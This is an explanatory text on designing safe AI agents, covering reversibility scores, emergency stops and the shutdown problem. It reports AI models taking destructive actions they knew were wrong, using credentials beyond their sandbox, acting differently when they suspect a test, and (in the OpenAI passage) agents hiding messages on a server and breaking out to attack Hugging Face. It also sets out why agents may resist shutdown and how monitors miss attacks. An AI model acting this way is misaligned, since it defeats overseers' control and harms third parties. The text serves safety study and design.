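People can usually tell when a film of a breaking vase is running backwards, because broken vases do not reassemble themselves. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used this asymmetry to estimate reversibility without a model of the world or a list of goals. They took pairs of observations from an agent's past runs, shuffled each pair, and trained a classifier to predict which came first. A change is probably reversible if the classifier cannot predict the order, and probably permanent if it predicts the order with near certainty.

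The score for an action is the probability that the old state *s* comes after the new state *s′*:

reversibility score = average of ψ(s′, s)

where ψ(x, y) is the estimated probability that *y* follows *x* when both occur in the same run. The baseline is therefore the state just before the action. The researchers prove that the true score is at least half the chance that the agent, behaving as it does now, returns to *s*. A score of 0.01 means that this chance is at most 2%.

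The program can subtract a penalty for actions with low scores, or reject them and make the agent choose again. In a world where walking on grass ruins it, an agent trained with rejection learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly. But its classifier had first learned from the runs of an agent that moved at random, and that earlier agent had presumably ruined some grass. An agent trained with the penalty learned to solve each of 1,000 Sokoban levels consistently.

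If the rental agent always searches for cars before it edits a note, the classifier may wrongly treat that order as the only one possible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the agent's behaviour varied. The designer must also set a threshold that is strict enough to prevent permanent damage but lax enough for the agent to learn its job. The score also doesn't reflect whether an action is worthwhile, so it rates breaking an egg for an omelette no better than breaking a vase.

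Later work has tried to fix some of these weaknesses. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a reversibility classifier to detect when the agent needs a person to step in. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for its fixed time window and single threshold, and combines a running estimate of reversibility with rollback. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the random goals of attainable utility preservation with the judgments of several overseers, and adjust the penalty according to how often harm occurs. POLAR, Kang and colleagues' guard for customer-service agents, also uses estimates of reversibility, but a person writes them.

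### Language models in the box world

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) put two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in the same grid with the box. The instructions covered the rules and the visible reward but did not mention safety. After each round of three attempts, the model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its guidance for the next round.

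When the models saw only the reward, they mostly pushed the box into the corner, typically getting a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35. Reviewing their attempts did not help. One model wrote itself the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction." When the models also received an unexplained warning after each dangerous step, both typically found the detour within three rounds and got visible and hidden scores of 43. One of them worked out that pushing the box from above was the dangerous move.

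Nobody had told the models that the box mattered, and a person given the same instructions might well have pushed it into the corner too, so the experiment is weak evidence that language models are careless. It does show that a capable model cannot deduce its principal's wishes from a reward that leaves them out. The warnings came from the hidden score, so somebody had to know what counted as damage, and each model had to do some damage first. When Claude received false alarms on a tenth or more of the harmless steps, its hidden score dropped back to 35.

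### How developers train current models

In ordinary work, a language model has a great advantage over the grid-world agents because it has learned from its training text that people value vases, backups and customer records, so nobody has to list them all. Developers can also describe the behaviour they want in words. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because the moment before such an action is usually the best time to stop and ask a person.

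Developers also reward care directly. OpenAI described an example in the November 2025 system card (a published report on a model's tests and risks) for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they came across changes a user had made while the models were working. It therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This addresses the sushi problem, where an agent blocks changes by others, using examples instead of a formula. This training helps most with the kinds of damage the developer thought to include.

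Models sometimes take actions they know are harmful. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen on everyday hazards, such as those involving allergies, drug interactions and child safety. To recognize each danger, an agent must combine two facts that are harmless on their own. *SEAM* finds that some agents know of the harm and cause it anyway.

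The cause seems to resemble the one in the box world, where finishing the task is worth more than avoiding the damage. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not believe the model has dangerous goals of its own, but it has seen the model willing to misbehave to complete tasks. If the cause is similar, teaching models more about which actions are dangerous will help less than changing what they are rewarded for in training.

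### What the 2026 tests measure

Some tests give agents ordinary tasks and check for damage along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) contains 150 coding cases in which an agent can complete its task and still do harm. Of these cases, 51.3% involve deleting, wiping or truncating data, for example when a script erases the earlier entries in a log. In 58%, the agent reaches things outside the scope of its task, and in 23% it loosens access permissions. The categories overlap. Because the researchers selected the cases, these percentages don't measure how often each kind of damage happens in practice. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead presents 50 situations in which an agent has already done harm and has to repair it.

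Developers also monitor real use. Anthropic found one class of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the Claude Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored, again in pursuit of the user's task. The figure covers only what the monitoring could detect. Not every trait improves with each version, since Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

The clearest sign of progress comes from a test of whether models stay within the access they have been given. Testers put Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported that month. PocketOS lost its database through this kind of behaviour, when an agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

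The drop is large, but some of it may reflect better recognition of tests. Mythos 5.2 said that it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not. A model may also treat real use as a test. In the security exercises described earlier, models damaged real systems while writing that they were in a simulation. A low rate in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use than of how it behaves in tests.

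### What training can and cannot replace

Training matters most for harms that no access rule can detect. Suppose one of the rental firm's customers cannot use pedals and has booked a car with hand controls. The car breaks down, and the agent assigns a replacement without hand controls. The permission software allows the change because the agent may edit bookings and the replacement is available. Only an agent that checks the customer's record against the car's, and acts on the mismatch, will prevent the mistake. Careful agents also leave people fewer mistakes to catch or repair.

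Training makes a harmful action less frequent but does not rule it out. If a model misused outside access in 3.1% of tempting situations, and the situations were independent, the chance of at least one misuse in a hundred of them would be about 96%. An agent presumably faces fewer temptations in ordinary work than in the test, but it may run for years and so could still face many.

Sandboxing and training work well together. Suppose that one sandbox in a hundred has a weakness that a model could exploit. At the tested rates, Mythos 5 would then misuse outside access in about 0.39% of tempting situations and Mythos 5.2 in about 0.03%. The sandbox reduces the risk a hundredfold, and the better training reduces it about thirteenfold. The sandbox's protection also stays in place when the firm changes models, whereas the firm has to test each new model's behaviour again. The calculation is too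 optimistic if a more capable model is also better at finding weaknesses.

Better training can justify fewer approval gates. Under the earlier rule for gates, with the same €500 cancellation and careful reviewer, asking for approval costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below 0.25%. The firm can use a few thousand past cancellations to check whether the rate is that low.

For an action that could cost €100,000, the same calculation gives an error rate of one in 80,000. To show with 95% confidence that its agent is that reliable, the firm would need about 240,000 representative trials in a row without a mistake. It would have to repeat the trials whenever the model changed, whereas it can remove the agent's permission in an afternoon.

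## Building an emergency stop

An emergency stop quickly halts or restricts a running system. Access limits, approval gates and careful training reduce how often a firm needs one, but each can fail. The firm may then have to stop the agent before anyone knows what went wrong. Politicians call this a kill switch, and members of the US Congress have introduced several bills on the subject.

The designer has six questions to answer. For the car-rental agent, the answers might be:

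| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers the stop? | An unusual number of charges or cancellations, or an employee who notices something wrong |
| Who may use it? | Any employee on duty can stop the agent, but only two managers can restart it. |
| What does it halt? | The agent's tool calls, its scheduled jobs and the emails in its outbox |
| What state does it leave? | Renters can still drive their cars, and customers' messages go to an employee. |
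| How fast does it work? | Within a minute of the alarm |
| How does the firm test it? | With an unannounced drill twice a year, outside office hours |

More people can stop the agent than can restart it, because a needless stop usually costs less than a premature restart.

An automatic trigger works only if the monitor detects the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, so employees and customers also need a way to raise the alarm. For a model still in development, the trigger can be an ability instead of an action. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests measurable thresholds, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, that would require a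 developer to halt or tighten security.

### Cutting power or stopping under control

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Category 1 is better when cutting the power immediately would prolong the danger. For example, a heavy saw blade may spin for a minute without power, but its motor could brake it in seconds.

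For an agent, the equivalent of a category 0 stop is to revoke all its credentials immediately, even halfway through a booking. In a category 1 stop, the software would refuse new tasks, allow ten seconds to finish or reverse the current step, and then revoke the credentials. A separate program should finish or reverse the step, since the agent itself may be faulty. A category 2 stop would pause the agent but leave its access in place. This is convenient for maintenance but too weak for an emergency, because anything that resumes the agent also restores its full access.

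All three categories rely on the assumption that a halted machine is harmless. Where this is true, the designer can make the system fail-safe, like the elevator whose brakes clamp when the cable snaps. An aircraft in flight has no harmless state, so its controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level. This costs more because it requires spare components that can take over.

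One product may need both designs. If the rental agent's payment tool fails, it should stop charging cards. But a customer whose car has broken down at night still needs an answer, so the phone line should switch to an employee. If the firm loses contact with a car, the car should still be driveable.

### When stopping is dangerous

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses the reports of an outside investigation to reconstruct what happened next. The taxi braked, hit the woman, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

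The manoeuvre was a safety feature meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. But the software had classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that the woman was under the car. The car stopped again only because her body was making a wheel slip; otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

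Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision it detects. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have wanted to avoid more criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic. Stranded cars were a real problem too. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, China, stopped where they were, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, AP (2026) reported. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) mentions some collisions but no reported injuries.

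The safe state depends on what is around the car, so a fixed rule will sometimes be wrong. If the car in San Francisco had stayed put, it would not have dragged the woman, but staying put was the wrong response on the ring road.

The number of cars that stop together also matters. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a communications or software fault had set off a "safe stop" mechanism whose designers had not allowed for so many cars stopping at once. The cause was still under investigation at the time.

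San Francisco had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. From about 5 pm, the requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, and some cars waited at the junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Not all of these were at dark signals, and after more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Still, Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that stalled cars blocked emergency crews and public transport in some places.

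It is sensible for one car that can't determine what to do to stop and request human help, but this fails when a single cause makes hundreds of cars request help from the same few people. During the blackout, Waymo directed its cars to park out of the way and brought them back to their depots in waves, as it explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It has since added an alert for sudden rises in help requests, and can now notify its cars that an area has lost power.

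### Knight Capital and the cost of delay

When a system does harm at a steady rate, the total is

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost money at all three stages. Its order router, the software that sends orders to the stock exchanges, was running discontinued code. Compliance Week reports that the router sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight traded 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

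Knight could have detected the fault before trading began, since an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying a related error. But the firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them in time. Once the market opened, the router kept sending orders while technicians looked for the cause, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool but had not connected it to the router, so the orders did not stop when they exceeded the firm's own limits. According to the US securities regulator's order penalising the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it, by removing the new software from seven servers where it was working correctly. The old, faulty code then ran on those servers too.

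If Knight had shut off the router after five minutes and diagnosed the fault afterwards, it would have lost about $51 million at the average rate. This estimate is rough because much of the damage came from the positions the orders left behind. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought by mistake and had sold about $3.15 billion in shares it did not own, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. A designer should therefore add to the formula any harm that continues after the stop.

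Regulators require trading firms to have controls that shorten each stage or lower the rate. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that an American rule that predates Knight's loss requires brokers to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The European rules are more specific about stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires alerts to appear within five seconds of the event. If a trading strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.

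The same regulation requires "kill functionality", a requirement Britain kept in *Resilience of Trading Systems*. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange it uses, and to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own kill function, partly for members whose systems can no longer delete their orders. Because a kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, even a perfect one would not have undone the trades Knight had already made.

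The rental firm can use the same formula. Its cap on card charges limits the rate to €4,000 an hour. Suppose a customer takes two hours to complain, an employee takes half an hour to decide, and finding the right switch takes ten minutes.

| Improvement | Detect | Decide | Act | Wrong charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 min | 30 min | 10 min | €10,667 |
| A faster switch | 120 min | 30 min | 1 min | €10,067 |
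| An automatic alarm | 5 min | 30 min | 10 min | €3,000 |
| An alarm that also pauses charging | 5 min | 0 min | 1 min | €400 |

The faster switch makes almost no difference, because the firm loses most of its time before anyone reaches for it.

If pausing is automatic, the firm will sometimes pause unnecessarily. If one alarm in ten is real, waiting half an hour for a person to decide costs an average of 0.1 × €2,000 = €200 per alarm. If an unnecessary pause only delays some payments and costs €50, the firm should pause first and investigate afterwards.

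### Three weeks from alert to stop at OpenAI

The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 had given the company several earlier warnings. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun to leave each other messages on an internal server for software packages, and used the same server to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supply the dates:

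| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test. |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opened an incident. It later rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. |
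| 8 July | Agents had created a new message board and were online again. |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. |

OpenAI detected the problem early but took 22 days from the June alert to begin stopping the tests. The people who responded in July did not know what the message board meant, although another team had seen it in May. The formula probably understates the harm in a case like this, because the agents shared what they found and their powers grew from day to day.

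OpenAI now requires staff responding to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, so half an hour would have been fast enough. It would be too slow for a system like Knight's, which lost about $300 million in half an hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that the half hour covers only checking an alert, and that OpenAI has not published how long it takes to stop an agent after an alert.

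### Who can stop what

No single switch turns off a large AI system, because it runs on many computers that may belong to several companies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the possible stops into levels, from the chips and buildings up to the software. The party with the technical power to intervene at each level may not be the system's developer or owner. Each level allows both narrow and broad actions. The table gives examples and shows who could usually carry them out.

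| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can usually act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Halt one request or session | Halt every agent on a company's account | The firm that uses the agent |
| Model access | Block one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone | The company that hosts the model |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses | The network operator |
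| Infrastructure | Disconnect one chip | Cut the power to a data centre | The data-centre operator |

The agent-level examples come from a product that Axios describes, made by the software company Salesforce. The product also blocks the credentials an agent needs. The rental firm can act only at the agent level. It can cut off its own agent but cannot withdraw the underlying model, so it should find out before signing a contract how to reach the people who can.

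Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents call for different stops. Blocking one account may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may be running in several places, so stopping it could require broader measures by several companies, which would also disrupt more uninvolved people. Before ordering a stop, an official would need to know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The harm continues while the official answers these questions, so companies should keep the contact details ready. These measures would not stop a model running from downloaded weights on a computer that nobody else can identify.

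### From slowing down to shutting down

People will hesitate to use an emergency stop that can only turn everything off. Graduated steps let them act while they are still unsure.

| Step | For the rental agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lower the cap from 20 charges an hour to two | One action may be enough to do the damage. |
| Disable one ability | Revoke the token for charging cards | Another tool may have the same effect. |
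| Suspend | Refuse all tool calls but keep the agent's records | Tasks stay half finished, and customers wait. |
| Return to an earlier version | Restore last month's model, instructions and tools | The earlier version may have the same fault. |
| Shut down | End every process and revoke every credential | Everything that depends on the agent stops too. |

The firm can skip steps. If the agent is sending customers' driving licences to strangers, an employee should suspend it immediately, because a suspension can be reversed but the disclosures cannot. If the agent is only writing clumsy emails, slowing it down gives the firm time to look into the problem. When nobody knows how serious the fault is, it is usually better to suspend the agent first and then restore its abilities one by one.

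Returning an agent to an earlier version is a repair more than an emergency measure. OpenAI needed about a day to replace its sycophantic model, and Knight spread the fault when it tried to remove new software from a running system. The firm should therefore suspend the agent before changing its version.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Suppose the stop comes after the agent has charged a customer €180 but before it has reserved the van. The agent can't refund the customer because the stop has revoked its credentials. The firm needs a separate recovery program with its own credentials, which reads the log of completed steps and either finishes the booking or refunds the charge. If the stop revoked that program's access as well, an employee would have to resolve every interrupted booking.

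An agent may also have started other agents, scheduled jobs for later or created new tokens. Ending the original process leaves all of these active. The firm should record which agent created each one, so that a single command can stop them all. It also has to check how long its tokens last. If an outside service accepts a token for an hour without checking whether the firm has revoked it, the stop may take an hour to work there.

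Some of what the agents leave behind after a stop may be outside the firm's control. OpenAI's agents gained a foothold in an application that belonged to a customer of another cloud company, and used it for later attacks. Stopping the test at OpenAI would not by itself have removed that foothold. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, so that nobody would start another copy by accident.

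Copies of the same software share its faults, even if only one copy has caused harm. Cruise kept the rest of its robotaxis on the road after the collision, and its chief executive called it extremely rare. Koopman recommends that companies suspend operations after a major accident. A suspension would have given Cruise time to find out whether its other cars would do the same.

Other services may depend on the system that stops. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown of a widely used model could disrupt daily work around the world, and that organisations need a plan for it. The rental firm could keep a list of the day's bookings that employees can read without the agent, and a phone number that a person answers. A second AI supplier would help only if it doesn't rely on the same model or data centre.

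### The stop in Article 14

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to believe that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

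The words "safe state" matter more than the button. A system that screens loan applications might halt halfway through a batch. If the bank's software treats every unprocessed application as rejected at midnight, the halt harms the applicants it was supposed to protect. To reach a safe state, the system would have to pass those applications to an employee and extend their deadlines. A reasonable reading is that, when an interruption would itself be dangerous, the system has to hand over to a person or a backup as it halts.

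Article 14 doesn't set a time limit, define a safe state for each kind of system or require drills, so a provider could install a button that meets the wording but takes far too long to stop the system. The European trading rules, with their five-second alerts, are a better model for fast systems. But regulators could write those rules only because all trading algorithms do roughly the same thing.

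### Judging a stop

An emergency stop should not depend on the system it has to stop, so its controls should run on separate computers with separate credentials, even if no one expects the agent to resist. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so they could have interfered with any stop that ran inside it. Salesforce says its product's kill order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but a buyer should test that before relying on it.

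A stop can also fail because the command never arrives. One remedy is to give the agent permission for only five minutes at a time, so that it halts unless another system renews the permission. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, is similar and would make AI chips run only with a valid licence. But a fault in the renewal system stops everything at once, so a designer who chooses this method has to make sure that a mass halt is safe.

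Drills show whether people can use the stop under pressure. Cruise had a written plan for responding to accidents, but its staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". Remote assistants could see the collision and the pull-over within seconds, yet Cruise's crisis team took more than six hours to establish that the car had dragged the woman. Koopman recommends regular practice and a script for passing information between teams. The rental firm's drills should cover a night when the usual manager is away, and a fault that affects all its agents at once.

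During the drill, someone should measure the time from the first harmful action to the last, because timing from the alarm leaves out the time taken to detect the problem. The firm can then multiply the slowest time by the highest rate its caps allow. If the slowest stop took 12 minutes and the caps allow €4,000 in charges an hour, the agent could make €800 in wrong charges before it stopped. If the firm cannot afford that amount, it can lower the cap the same day while it works on a faster stop.

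The restart should be tested separately. Releasing the emergency-stop button on an industrial machine must not restart it, and somebody has to start it deliberately. OpenAI resumed its tests in July before it understood what its agents had been doing, and within days the agents had rebuilt their message board. A firm should find the cause before it restarts, issue new credentials, and restore the agent's abilities in stages, starting with read-only ones. An employee should also check the outbox before the restart, because a confirmation that the agent wrote before the stop may promise a car that someone else has since rented.

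## Whether an AI system will accept being shut down

An emergency stop can fail because the agent interferes with it. Simple programs cannot do this, but an agent that runs commands, sends messages and copies files might find a way. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that such an agent would often have a reason to interfere, whatever task its designers had given it.

### The incentive to keep running

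An agent that chooses whatever best serves its goal will usually avoid being shut down, even if it has no fear of death, because it can do nothing for the goal afterwards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley quotes Stuart Russell's summary of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", in *The shutdown problem* (2024).

Suppose the car-rental agent's only goal is to complete bookings. It expects to complete 40 more today, but a manager is about to shut it down. If it can block the shutdown in the time two bookings take, it will complete 38 more instead of none.

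Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once. If one of them is to respect people's wishes, blocking a shutdown would defeat that goal. Thorstad is mainly concerned with the claim that people could not switch off an AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe. He argues that this claim needs further assumptions about what the AI values, since a catastrophe would ruin most goals too.

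The objection is correct but only partly reassuring to a designer. The booking agent's goal is an ordinary one that happens to leave out the manager's wishes, and designers often make such omissions.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show that trained agents would probably resist shutdown. They assumed that training does not limit what an agent values in new situations, so all possible values are equally likely. If a new situation offers one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most possible values favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that real systems generalise from experience. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one.

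### Why paying an agent to shut down fails

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the desired behaviour in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves people's ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

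They then studied one small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a score, and the score should meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious solution is to give the agent points for shutting down, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if nobody presses the shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. The agent can give up one of those 10 points to lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows its average score.

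| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

An agent that gets too little reward for shutting down will try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and one that gets too much will try to get it pressed. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with too much reward for shutting down might deliberately cause harm to persuade people to press the button. They prove that both problems arise whenever the agent can give up some reward to influence whether the button is pressed.

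If an agent's reward for being shut down exactly equals the reward it would expect from continuing, it has no incentive to cause or prevent shutdown. But the reward it can expect from continuing changes as it works, so the shutdown reward would have to change too. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button, so it would still not be fully corrigible.

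Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still benefit from getting its way, so it would have a reason to look for methods the penalty didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They think it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

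Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately using the incentive in the table's second row by giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. The AI would do useful work in order to be shut down. If it gained a dangerous ability, it would presumably use it to shut itself down, which would alert its developers. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can prevent the AI from manipulating people into shutting it down, and the proposal depends heavily on this.

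### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot a reason to value its off switch. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. If the person switches it off, that is evidence that its plan was bad. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.9 and −20 with a probability of 0.1. Acting at once is worth

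0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

A person who always decides correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

The robot therefore waits only if 9 − 11e > 7, that is, if the person errs less than about 18% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This holds for the same reason that keeping an option open has value.

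The robot becomes less willing to wait as it becomes more confident. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it waits only if the person's error rate, e, is below about 2%. A completely certain robot will not wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes.

A robot should not always let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. But a robot that is confident in a mistaken goal would also keep an adult from switching it off.

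They also derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how closely the person's decisions track the value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

An AI system has more reason to wait for a person's decision when it is less certain of an action's value and when the person judges that value more accurately. Real reviewers may not be accurate enough to make waiting the better choice. Users of Anthropic's coding agent refuse about 3% of its requests, and the company's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous ones. In the example, waiting for a reviewer with those two refusal rates would be worth about 7.0, no more than acting at once.

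A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In the simulations, the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Critics have questioned several of the game's assumptions:

- **The robot's uncertainty covers the right things.** Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that should maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It might test whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty would not include the possibility that satisfaction was the wrong goal.
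- **The person sees everything that matters.** *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can have new reasons to disable its switch when it and the person each see only part of the situation. For example, the rental agent may know that a car has failed a brake test, while the employee sees only a paid booking and would refuse to cancel it. The agent could explain, but it can't pass on everything it has read.
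- **The switch is the robot's only source of information.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.
- **Beliefs and errors follow convenient curves.** *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot does for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

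### Interruptions during training

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its rewards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) summarises how Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem. They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that what the agent eventually learns should be equally good whether or not people interrupted it during training.

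Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. For example, a robot might move washed cars across the rental firm's yard. A completed trip past the office is worth 10, and a longer route behind the building is worth 7. Staff stop the robot on half of its trips past the office, and a stopped trip is worth 0.

Two standard learning methods value the office route differently. Leaving out discounts for delay, they estimate the value of a step as follows:

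- **Sarsa:** the immediate reward plus the value of the action the agent *actually takes* next.
- **Q-learning:** the immediate reward plus the value of the *best available* action next.

Sarsa includes the forced stops in its average. It values the office route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to go behind the building, where nobody stops it. Q-learning uses the value of the best action at the office, which is to keep driving, so its estimate stays at 10. The robot then learns from the stops that stopping earns nothing, but it does not learn to avoid the route.

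Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about the best behaviour while the agent behaves differently. It is safely interruptible only if the agent still explores enough, so people must not interrupt the agent constantly early in training. Orseau and Armstrong also show how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible.

This result covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. An agent could also read about the off switch in a document and work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. Developers also mostly train language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the model actually does, so they can't assume that their models have this protection.

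### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asked how general the problem is, without assuming that an agent maximises a score. In his theorems, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it behaves as though it does. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to stop it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

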